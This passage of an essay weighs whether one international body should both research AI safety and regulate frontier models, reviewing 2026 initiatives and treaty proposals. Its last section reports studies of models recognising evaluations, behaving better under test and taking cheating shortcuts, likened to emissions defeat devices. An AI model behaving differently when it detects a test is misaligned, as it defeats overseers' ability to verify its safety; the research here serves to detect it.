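# Combining safety research and regulation in one international AI institution

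## What is to be combined, and where matters stand

An international AI institution would be a body that states create by agreement to deal with the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. No such body exists. In September 2026 some twenty governments asked the members of the United Nations to explore creating one, and left most of its design open.

Some people who favour an international AI institution picture a laboratory where scientists from many countries would study how AI systems fail and how to make them safer, while others picture an authority that writes rules for AI developers, checks compliance and enforces them. One institution could do both jobs, and whether it should is an old question in the design of safety agencies. The scientists who study a hazard usually know best where to set a limit. But they may be poor judges of a rule based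 on their own findings, and governments may trust those findings less when they can lead to penalties. Since nobody has tried the combination for AI at international level, the arguments draw on experience from nuclear inspectorates, environmental treaties, national safety agencies and the new AI institutes run by several governments.

### The kinds of work

*Technical safety research* is scientific work on measuring and reducing the dangers of AI systems, including inventing tests and building safeguards. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a leaders' appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland, warned that capable AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in tests. A team does technical safety research when it works out how a model did this and then builds a test environment that prevents it.

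In a *scientific assessment*, experts review what researchers already know, without running new experiments. At the close of the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, the UK government announced that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. A minister can learn from such a report whether specialists agree about a danger, but not whether a model released last week is safe.

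*Rule-setting* means deciding what developers or states must do, whether through a binding rule or a standard. Computer Weekly reported in *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* that 27 governments and the European Union agreed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. The agreement had no legal force, but it is an example of rule-setting. Although experiments can help to estimate a risk, somebody still has to choose how much of it to accept.

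*Verification* is checking whether developers or states follow a rule, through reports, tests or inspections. If a rule forbids the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, outside testers verify compliance by measuring how much help a new model gives, and inspectors do so by confirming that the developer ran the required tests. Much of this work consists of *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers use evaluations too, which is one reason research and verification are harder to separate in AI than in most fields. The same test counts as research when a scientist runs it to learn something and as verification when an official runs it to decide whether a company may proceed. When an official runs it, the company has a motive to prepare for the test or dispute the result.

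*Enforcement* means imposing a consequence for breaking a rule. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend cybersecurity rules to data centres, require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and raise the penalties for non-compliance (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). If a data centre that trains AI models concealed such an attack, fining it would be enforcement.

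Campaigners already separate some of these tasks. Gizmodo reported in *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* that a group of experts who want international "red lines" for AI had proposed three pillars for an agreement: a list of prohibitions, verification mechanisms that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee implementation. Research is not among them, so such an agreement would need someone else to supply the tests and to notice when a prohibition no longer matched what the systems could do.

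### Five arrangements, from closest to most distant

The choice is wider than "together" or "apart".

1. One unit does both. The same people devise a test and later use it to pass or fail a model. Nothing that a scientist learns gets lost on its way to a decision, but nobody in the unit has the job of doubting it.
2. One agency has functional separation. Scientists and decision-makers work in different units under one head, and rules govern the contact between them. A researcher might brief the enforcement staff, for instance, but have no vote on a case. Congress gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission roughly this shape, with a research office beside the offices that license reactors.
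3. Sister bodies work under one treaty. States create a scientific body and a compliance body, each with its own staff, and both answer to the same conference of member states. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer comes close to this. Expert panels advise the member states, and a separate committee looks into states that miss their obligations.
4. A regulator relies on a technical support organisation, a separate expert institute that does research and analysis for it. The regulator decides and the institute has no power over companies. Part of the institute's work is *confirmatory research*, which tests the safety claims of the companies that the regulator oversees. Germany's nuclear authorities have long used a non-profit research company, GRS, in this way.
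5. The institutions have no connection. Scientists publish, and a regulator somewhere else reads the work or does not. Neither side has a duty to ask the other anything or to answer.

An *integrated agency* is one institution that does technical safety research and also sets, verifies or enforces rules. The term covers both the single unit and the agency with functional separation. Sister bodies are a borderline case. They are formally separate, but a diplomat might well describe the whole treaty system as one organisation, because member states attend one conference and may pay one bill. People who support "combining" research and regulation may therefore want different things.

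Formal separation is also an imperfect guide to independence. A support institute that gets all its money from one regulator may be less free to publish an awkward result than a research office inside the regulator with its own budget. An institution can also treat its functions differently, for example by putting research and verification in neighbouring offices and leaving enforcement entirely to states. That arrangement seems more likely for AI than a world regulator with a laboratory and the power to fine.

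### Research and promotion

Critics who say a safety agency has a conflict of interest are often objecting to a *promotion mandate*, a legal duty to develop or spread the technology that the agency also oversees. The usual example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had to build up the nuclear industry as well as license it, until Congress broke the commission up. The commission also did safety research, but citing its history against any regulator that has its own scientists confuses that research with promotion. Discovering a real danger hinders promotion but is part of a safety researcher's job. Researchers can have interests that distort their judgement, such as attachment to their own methods, but these do not push them steadily towards leniency as a duty to promote does.

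For AI, the distinction matters in practice because diplomats tend to negotiate safety and access together. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, participants called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks. They also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In the Cabinet Office's legally non-binding *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore both closer cooperation on testing AI systems and the commercial adoption of new AI hardware.

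None of this creates a conflict of interest yet. But countries with little computing power have good reason to ask for some in return for joining a safety regime. If one institution supplied that computing power and also judged whether the models running on it were safe, it would in effect have a mandate to promote AI, which it would not have if it shared only its testing expertise.

### What enforcement can mean between states

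An international body has no police to enforce its rules on companies. States usually take on obligations by treaty, and each state then binds the developers on its territory through its own law. Most international enforcement is therefore pressure on governments, which varies in strength.

The rest builds on consent to inspection, where a state agrees in advance to admit inspectors to, say, its large data centres. If it later turns them away, other governments learn something from the refusal even though no inspector has seen anything. The institution goes further when it publishes its findings. It announces, for example, that a state has failed to make its developers run the required tests, and leaves voters, customers and other governments to react.

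A treaty can also provide for the loss of privileges, such as voting rights or technical help. This works only if members value what they would lose. A research arm could therefore strengthen enforcement, because a state that depends on the institution's test methods or its early warnings about dangerous capabilities has more to lose from suspension than a state that only attends meetings.

Trade measures are harsher. Members might stop selling AI chips to an offender or stop buying its AI services. They would have to carry out these measures themselves, at some cost to their own firms. Finally, the institution could refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions that every UN member must apply. Any of the council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto these sanctions, so referral is a much greater threat to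 some states than to others.

The severity of a finding's consequences also matters for the science. Lawyers and diplomats, as well as reviewers, will scrutinize a laboratory finding that might trigger a chip embargo.

### The position in December 2026

The September appeal, from Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland, appeared on the 21st. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations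 to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Stanciuc paraphrased the middle task as verifying compliance, which is more than the leaders asked for. An institution could enable verification by publishing test methods and approving independent evaluators, without inspecting anything. To verify compliance itself, it would need staff and rights of access. The place of research in the plan is also uncertain. The signatories wanted all regions to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", but they gave that task to governments and regional organisations. They gave the proposed institution no enforcement powers. On a close reading, they asked states to consider a rule-setting body with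 some part in verification, and left open whether it would have a laboratory.

Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the appeal by 22 September. Russia is also missing from the list published by the President of the Republic of Finland, so the appeal began without any permanent member of the Security Council. This weakens it considerably, because without American and Chinese participation an institution could not inspect many of the companies that build the most capable models, and referral to the Security Council would not be a credible threat against the countries that matter most.

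France took its own initiative on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also agreed to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They have thus begun to pool safety research, but national authorities still oversee compliance with safety standards. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that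 the declaration lacks teeth.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed the Bridgetown summit by asking member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place. Xinhua reported that he also wanted countries to have independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, largely urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

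The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods "to evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Evaluation and verification may be tasks for different people, since measuring a risk is research, while verification involves checking compliance. Guterres named no institution to do either. He wanted states to build on the UN's existing scientific panel on AI and its forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But he is stepping down after a decade in office, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, and his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

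Britain has chosen a different forum, the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency it holds in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee of plans for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He quoted a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced models. The institute's staff wrote that developers already rely on AI to build new models and that there are signs this is speeding up progress, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner.

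The compact would cover human control over AI systems, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent safety checks. EconoTimes describes its fourth element as safeguards against misuse, but Business Quarter describes it as steering the technology towards beneficial uses, which sounds closer to promotion. None of these elements requires a new institution. For now the AI Security Institute is to draft standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain has offered other countries its expertise. If that continued, the institute would act rather like a technical support organisation for the G20, but one government would pay for it and appoint its leaders, and other members might reasonably object to that.

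Burnham wants common international principles before a dedicated British AI law, for which the government has set no timetable. The one-year deadline that Guterres proposed expires in the same month as the G20 summit. The United States, China, France, Japan and India, all absent from the September appeal, are members of the G20, but Barbados is not.

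## What proposals for an international AI body would combine

The leaders who signed the September appeal left open whether their institution would have a laboratory. Academics and campaigners have been drafting AI institutions in more detail since 2023, and many of their drafts either include a laboratory or rule one out. A draft can show whether a design is coherent, for example whether the inspectors would have any tests to use and who could overrule the scientists, but it isn't evidence that states would join or that the institution would work, because nobody has built one. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals in *International AI Institutions* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) and found most of them vague about the attributes an institution would need.

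### Schemes that keep research and regulation apart

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the international governance of AI into eight functions. The four that concern science and technology are doing or supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The four that concern rules are setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data.

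They then grouped these functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, much as the UN's climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology. An AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would bring together leading researchers and give them large amounts of computing power.

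At the end of the paper, Ho and colleagues briefly consider mergers. They call the commission and the research project "an obvious pairing", since the commission could begin to run experiments or the project could begin to write assessments. They add that the access body would do safety research anyway and could grow into a research project. Neither merger includes the standards body. They don't explain why, and they say they are not defending their grouping as the most promising one, so the paper is not a case against an integrated agency. The nearest thing to a reason is their warning that the commission would need a clear buffer between its experts and policymakers with national interests to protect. If an assessment might be politicised when it only informs governments, the risk is presumably greater when the same organisation can penalise them.

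However, their own definitions make safety research and regulation hard to separate, because they list evaluations under both safety research and compliance monitoring. The research project and the standards body would therefore both need people who can evaluate models. Ho and colleagues described safety talent as very scarce, so strict separation would have two new institutions competing for the same few specialists.

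Maas and Villalobos sorted proposals into seven models and suggested four hybrids for further study. One combines scientific assessment, joint research and the sharing of scientific benefits. Another combines scientific and political consensus-building, and possibly emergency response. A "centralized control institution" would limit the spread of the technology and control who may use it. An "integrated regulator" would add monitoring and verification to the coordination of rules, but would have no research arm. The four are only examples, and none combines a laboratory with a regulator. However, Maas and Villalobos observe that some proposals for a joint laboratory include enforcement powers to stop anyone else from doing the same work.

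### Laboratories with a monopoly

Designers of international AI bodies have come to combine research and regulation mainly because they fear that competition makes developers cut corners on safety. They conclude that one joint laboratory should do the most dangerous work. But moving the work there achieves little if everyone else carries on, so the laboratory needs a legal limit on other developers, inspectors to check compliance and some means of enforcement. An early version of this idea, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have given an international authority a monopoly over nuclear activities, but states never carried it out.

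Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which they called a "CERN for AI". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most mental tasks.) Scientists from all the signatory countries would work there, researching how to control powerful systems. Unlike CERN, it would also set up the emergency infrastructure for world leaders to halt AI development or deployment quickly. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) drafted a treaty that would create a single organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. This is about as close as the published drafts come to putting every function in one agency.

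The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), by Tolga Bilge, has a commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the limits in these drafts, which are mostly set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Miotti and Wasil would regulate models from 10²¹ operations and reserve those above 10²⁴ for MAGIC. Bilge would give the laboratory sole charge of models above 10²³ and prohibit anyone, including the laboratory, from training a model above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

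Those numbers are out of date. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that OpenAI trained its 2023 model GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Under TAISC, the joint laboratory could have built GPT-4 but hardly anything larger, and companies would have been limited to a two-hundredth as many operations. By September 2024, according to Belfield, the usual threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ operations, four times TAISC's absolute ceiling. Negotiators can change a number, and Miotti and Wasil wanted states to review theirs at least once a year, but negotiators can't easily give a laboratory a monopoly over systems that many companies already sell.

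Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, worked out the division of labour in more detail. They wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Their safety protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk to the global public:

- Systems with negligible risk need no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk need a licence, which national bodies can issue under global standards.
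- Systems with tolerable risk may exist only in an international joint laboratory.
- Systems with unacceptable risk are banned until better safeguards exist.

Five bodies would run the system. A political council sets the thresholds between tiers and decides on enforcement. A scientific commission estimates how risky each type of system is. An agency writes the licensing standards, accredits the national bodies that apply them, monitors states and recommends penalties for member states to impose. A laboratory trains the systems that nobody else may train and does safety research for the global community. An adjudicator settles disputes.

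The split between commission and council separates estimating a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers then work out whether a given plant meets that limit.

For AI, the separation between science and regulation would probably be incomplete. When scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to use the most conservative estimate within a reasonable range, partly to give developers a motive to improve the science. Whoever decides which estimates are reasonable, presumably someone on the scientific commission, would then come close to deciding the tier.

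As a check, the laboratory may train a system above the licence limit only if the agency recommends it and the council agrees. But the laboratory is meant to deliver benefits to the world as well as safety research, and the member states on the council would have paid for it and would want results. This interest in results is closer to a promotion mandate than to the ordinary interests of safety researchers, and it comes from letting the laboratory build frontier systems. A smaller laboratory that only studied other people's models would have less to gain from a lenient decision.

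The campaign group ControlAI also pairs an international research body, which it calls GUARD, with controls on everyone else. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), begins with national measures to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. In the next phase, international institutions would keep those controls in place. Miotti and Bilge both helped write the plan. A small group of people wrote MAGIC, TAISC and *A Narrow Path*, so the agreement between the three proposals is weaker evidence than it seems.

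### Inspectorates and certifiers

Belfield proposed four institutions: national regulation, an International AI Agency, an agreement on chips, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies to train frontier models. The agency would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. It would set safeguards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access. The chip agreement would support the agency by denying advanced chips to states without certified regulation.

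The agency supports research as one of several benefits, while another organisation trains the largest models. Belfield openly wants the agency to have a dual mandate and writes that it should promote frontier AI development rather than try to prevent it. Separating the two organisations keeps the inspectors away from a laboratory they might be tempted to favour, but the dual mandate gives them a duty to spread the technology they inspect. Someone worried about conflicts of interest might well prefer the reverse, with safety research inside the agency and promotion outside it.

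Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would need much less science and have no laboratory. Their International AI Organization would set standards and certify whole countries, leaving each government to regulate its own developers. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. One reason for certifying countries, according to the Institute for Law & AI review, is that industrial secrets are less likely to spread if international inspectors do not visit companies. The organisation could still offer monitoring to governments that lack the capacity to do it themselves.

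The contrast with Belfield suggests that a regulator's need for research depends on what it verifies. Auditors and lawyers can judge whether a country has a competent regulator, but judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires people who can devise a test for that and notice when the test stops working.

What an authority would need also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence that their systems are safe, as companies must in other high-risk industries. A regulator could then manage with expert reviewers. The researcher Luca Righetti, by contrast, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests clear enough to justify a pause. Righetti's example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could create a biological weapon. An authority that had to run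 such trials, or safe substitutes for them, would need something like its own laboratory.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is meant to prevent superintelligence. The drafters call the text illustrative and say they are not well versed in international law, but it is more specific than most proposals. *Article III* creates an International Superintelligence Agency with divisions for tracking chips, verifying how their owners use them, and "Research Controls". In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits on computing power or the boundaries of forbidden research for thirty days without the executive council's approval. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on that council but no veto over inspections.

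Member states must pay for the agency's regular work but may choose whether to contribute to safety research, so in a tight year the researchers might go unpaid while the inspectors still get their salaries. The agency would also fund some AI research and forbid other AI research, so its staff would have to rule on work that competes with projects they support. This problem hardly arises in the other drafts.

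Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty that relies mainly on national AI safety institutes. The institutes would set the threshold for oversight and evaluate models above it. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that its developer paused. An international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Although the treaty creates no world laboratory and leaves enforcement to states, it combines research and regulation inside each country, because the institutes that research new tests would also set the threshold and judge the models. It also makes no exception for an international laboratory, which avoids the question of who would stop one.

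A group of scientists from East and West has called for a looser international body, as reported in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. It would bring national AI safety authorities together, help develop safety regulations and eventually audit them across jurisdictions.

| Design | Who does safety research | Who sets or checks the rules | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | AI Safety Project | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Separate institutions |
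| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Joint laboratory | Council and agency, advised by a scientific commission | Sister bodies under one protocol |
| Miotti and Wasil | One treaty organisation | The same organisation | Integrated agency |
| TAISC | Joint AI Safety Laboratory | International commission | Laboratory and commission under one treaty |
| Belfield | International AI Agency promotes it | The same agency | Research support inside the regulator, frontier training outside |
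| Trager and colleagues | Nobody in particular | International AI Organization, through national regulators | No research arm |
| *Article III* | Voluntary contributions pay for it | International Superintelligence Agency | Inspectorate with optional research |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National safety institutes | The same institutes, with states enforcing | Combined at national level |

### "CERN for AI" or "IAEA for AI"

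Readers can learn little about a proposed body from whether it is called a CERN or an IAEA, though people often present the choice that way. Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence used "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory, for an open laboratory that would speed up the development and use of AI, with data flowing freely between partners. MAGIC, which also takes its name from CERN, would release a breakthrough only after proving it safe. Belfield's proposed IAEA would promote research.

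Critics of the IAEA comparison say that governments do not agree about AI risk as they did about nuclear risk in the 1950s, and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield answers that evaluations will produce the evidence of risk that governments lack. If states will accept inspection only after evaluations have convinced them of the danger, some of the research has to come before the regulator. On inspection, Belfield argues that training a frontier model takes a huge and visible data centre, even if the finished model is only a file. This argument depends on continued growth in the computing power that frontier models need. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

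Kaushik and Korda criticise the CERN comparison. According to Maas and Villalobos's summary, they argue that a giant government project suits a single goal, such as building a bomb, but that safety researchers disagree about what their goal is. This objection applies less to a laboratory that funds several approaches or concentrates on testing than to one with a single programme.

Ho and colleagues discuss several practical objections to a joint laboratory and possible remedies for them. These remedies tend to work less well when the laboratory belongs to a regulator.

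One objection is that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from AI companies, where they can study the models closely and where somebody needs to understand the risks. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments or advisory roles for company researchers. That seems sensible for a pure laboratory, but in an integrated agency it would put employees of regulated companies beside the officials who regulate them. The agency would have to accept the conflict of interest or do without the experts. But good engineers may not want to spend a career checking paperwork, and Akash Wasil and colleagues think joint research may help attract technical talent to the institutions that oversee an agreement.

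Companies might also refuse access to their models. Ho and colleagues reply that researchers can do much of their testing through an API, the interface a company offers to outside software, and that work on a model's internals may not require the newest systems. But an inspector has to test the model that is about to go on sale. Merlin Stein and colleagues, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, recommend that public auditors with security clearance evaluate critical risks, with access to a model's inner workings. Verification therefore requires more access than much research does. A regulator might have a legal right to that access, though, while the AI Safety Project would have to negotiate with each developer. This is probably the best practical argument for combining research and regulation, provided that the companies' home governments grant the right.

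Access in turn creates a risk of leaks. A visiting scientist could copy a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or learn enough to reproduce the model. Ho and colleagues would limit the laboratory's membership, divide up sensitive information and control how researchers use the models. A laboratory can work with a small membership, but a regulator that admits only a few friendly states will struggle to persuade others to obey its rules. Marta Ziosi and colleagues expect that national institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, and would then have to recognise each other's results. An international body would then mostly check tests that the national institutes had run.

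A laboratory with a monopoly would also collect the most dangerous models in one place. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had yet reached the level of security at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff. The joint laboratory would need better security than these companies while employing people from rival states.

Another objection is that the world lacks enforcement more than it lacks research. Scholefield and colleagues cite a finding by Steven Hoffman and colleagues that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. They also consider trade and benefit-sharing more promising ways to attract members than joint research. If they are right, a laboratory would give countries little reason to join, whatever its scientific value.

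But enforcement depends on research that is not finished. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that many of the technologies for monitoring computing power need much more work before anyone can use them. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Without better tests, a regulator with full legal powers would still not know which models to stop. It mostly needs ways to measure dangerous capabilities and to check how data centres use their chips. Universities and companies can continue other safety research. An inspectorate with a modest laboratory for research on testing and monitoring would not need to be as large as CERN, but it could not be as open.

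### From drafts to negotiation

Some scholars would strengthen the existing mixture of summits, standards bodies and safety institutes rather than create a new institution now. Scholefield and colleagues report that these scholars cite rivalry between states, different approaches to regulation in the United States, China and the European Union, and the slowness of treaty negotiations. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members likewise committed to a scientific panel for assessment and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for discussion, but not to a regulator.

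In September 2026, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urged international legal efforts to regulate AI after company leaders had warned of its dangers. A day later, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as risks that the world has already governed. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that inspects for chemical weapons. Their two precedents involve different kinds of institution. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear sites to check what states have declared, whereas the World Health Organization mostly advises and coordinates, and relies heavily on governments to report outbreaks. The Elders, a group of former leaders to which Robinson belongs, had already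 chosen the nuclear model in 2023, when it asked for an International AI Safety Agency that would draw on the IAEA.

In the same month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) called for an immediate ban, without waiting for another warning shot. A ban needs inspectors from the start, but not the joint laboratory that Miotti's 2023 designs included to continue work on advanced AI. Someone would still have to recognise when a system was approaching the forbidden level.

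Rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). Cass-Beggs and colleagues feared that governments would adopt badly designed measures in a sudden crisis, and wanted to test the designs in advance. When the institution is founded could also determine which functions it combines. Governments can agree to halt some kinds of training much faster than they can recruit a scientific staff, so a body founded in an emergency would probably start as an inspectorate and rely on the national institutes for scientific work.

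## How a research finding would become an enforced rule

Whether its scientists work in-house or in national institutes, an international body can enforce a laboratory finding only after somebody has turned it into a test, a limit and a rule that inspectors can check. The people who do each of these jobs depend on the others.

*Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) describes this process as a cycle between research and regulation. Researchers study the risks of a new technology and turn what they learn into recommendations. Regulators act on these, then fund research into the questions that remain. Frazier, a law professor, uses car safety as an example. Insurers and governments collect accident reports. Engineers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and at the US road safety regulator use the reports to design crash tests, and publish the protocols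 and results. Regulators then update their safety standards and change what crash reports must include, which gives the engineers better data for the next round.

Frazier concludes that research should come before regulation, and favours an international body that does only research. The car example only partly supports this. The US regulator is an integrated agency that both runs crash tests and writes standards, while the insurers' institute has no legal power over carmakers. The cycle of research and regulation has involved both institutions side by side. It also started late, and Frazier writes that for decades people discovered the dangers of cars mostly through bad luck.

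*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how Volkswagen's software detected when a car was on a test bench and changed the engine settings, so that the car was much cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. AI developers and regulators now face a similar problem. If researchers find that a model behaves better when it detects a test, a pass no longer proves that the model complies with the rules in ordinary use, and any agency that relied on passes has to change its procedures.

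### From a suspicion to a valid test

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The problem affects companies in more than one country. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level.

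At this stage scientists need officials to give them incident reports, records of real use, and access to models, which today's institutes get to varying degrees. Inspectors may well see the problem first, if a model that passed every test keeps appearing in incident reports. Rule-makers, in turn, need scientists to report a suspicion early and to say how weak the evidence is.

The next step is to devise a test. Researchers have to measure both whether a model can recognise an evaluation and whether it then behaves differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested recognition in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.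 Because they asked the models directly, Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted.

In November, peralice (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, looked at behaviour instead in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt included one more sentence, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same addition lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

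Scientists designing such tests need rule-makers to say which behaviour matters. A test for cheating on programming tasks, for example, may reveal little about whether a model would sabotage someone's research. Scientists also need to know what access inspectors will have. Li and colleagues' method works through a model's ordinary interface, so inspectors could use it without seeing the model's internals.

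Someone must then show that the test measures what it is supposed to measure, and here the evidence is less clear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and the effect went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The extra sentence in the Fable experiment may therefore have worked because it revealed that behaviour was being examined. I would not be surprised if both effects exist in different models.

 

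So an agency would be acting too soon if it based a rule on the Fable result alone. But both experiments support the narrower conclusion that a model can behave better or worse in use than it does in a test.

Testers also cannot rely on what models write about being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internals are open to researchers. They could use each model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary prompts better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one. The evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's caution that the newer model might be less aware of tests,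 or might only show its awareness less.

Scores also depend on the comparison data. Li and colleagues found that the model used to produce the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in their scores, enough to change the ranking of models. A company that supplied its own comparison data could improve its result without changing its model.

Scientists therefore need permission to say that a test isn't valid yet. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs referred too often to being tested. Inspectors working to a legal deadline would also need to be able to return a formal verdict of "no finding" instead of pass or fail. Rule-makers need scientists to tell them how often a safe model fails the test and how often a dangerous one passes.

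### Setting a limit and proving compliance

Ferrara borrows the legal term *defeat device* from car regulation and applies it to AI systems that meet three conditions. Something in the input distinguishes tests from real use, the system changes its behaviour in response without anyone having declared this, and it does better on the test's stated criterion as a result. In symbols, the advantage is

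average score in tests − average score in real use ≥ Δ

where Δ is some margin above zero. Rule-makers have to choose Δ, and they need to know how noisy the measurement is before they do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can vary by about 5 to 20 percentage points with the format of the questions, so a margin of 2 points would mostly catch noise.

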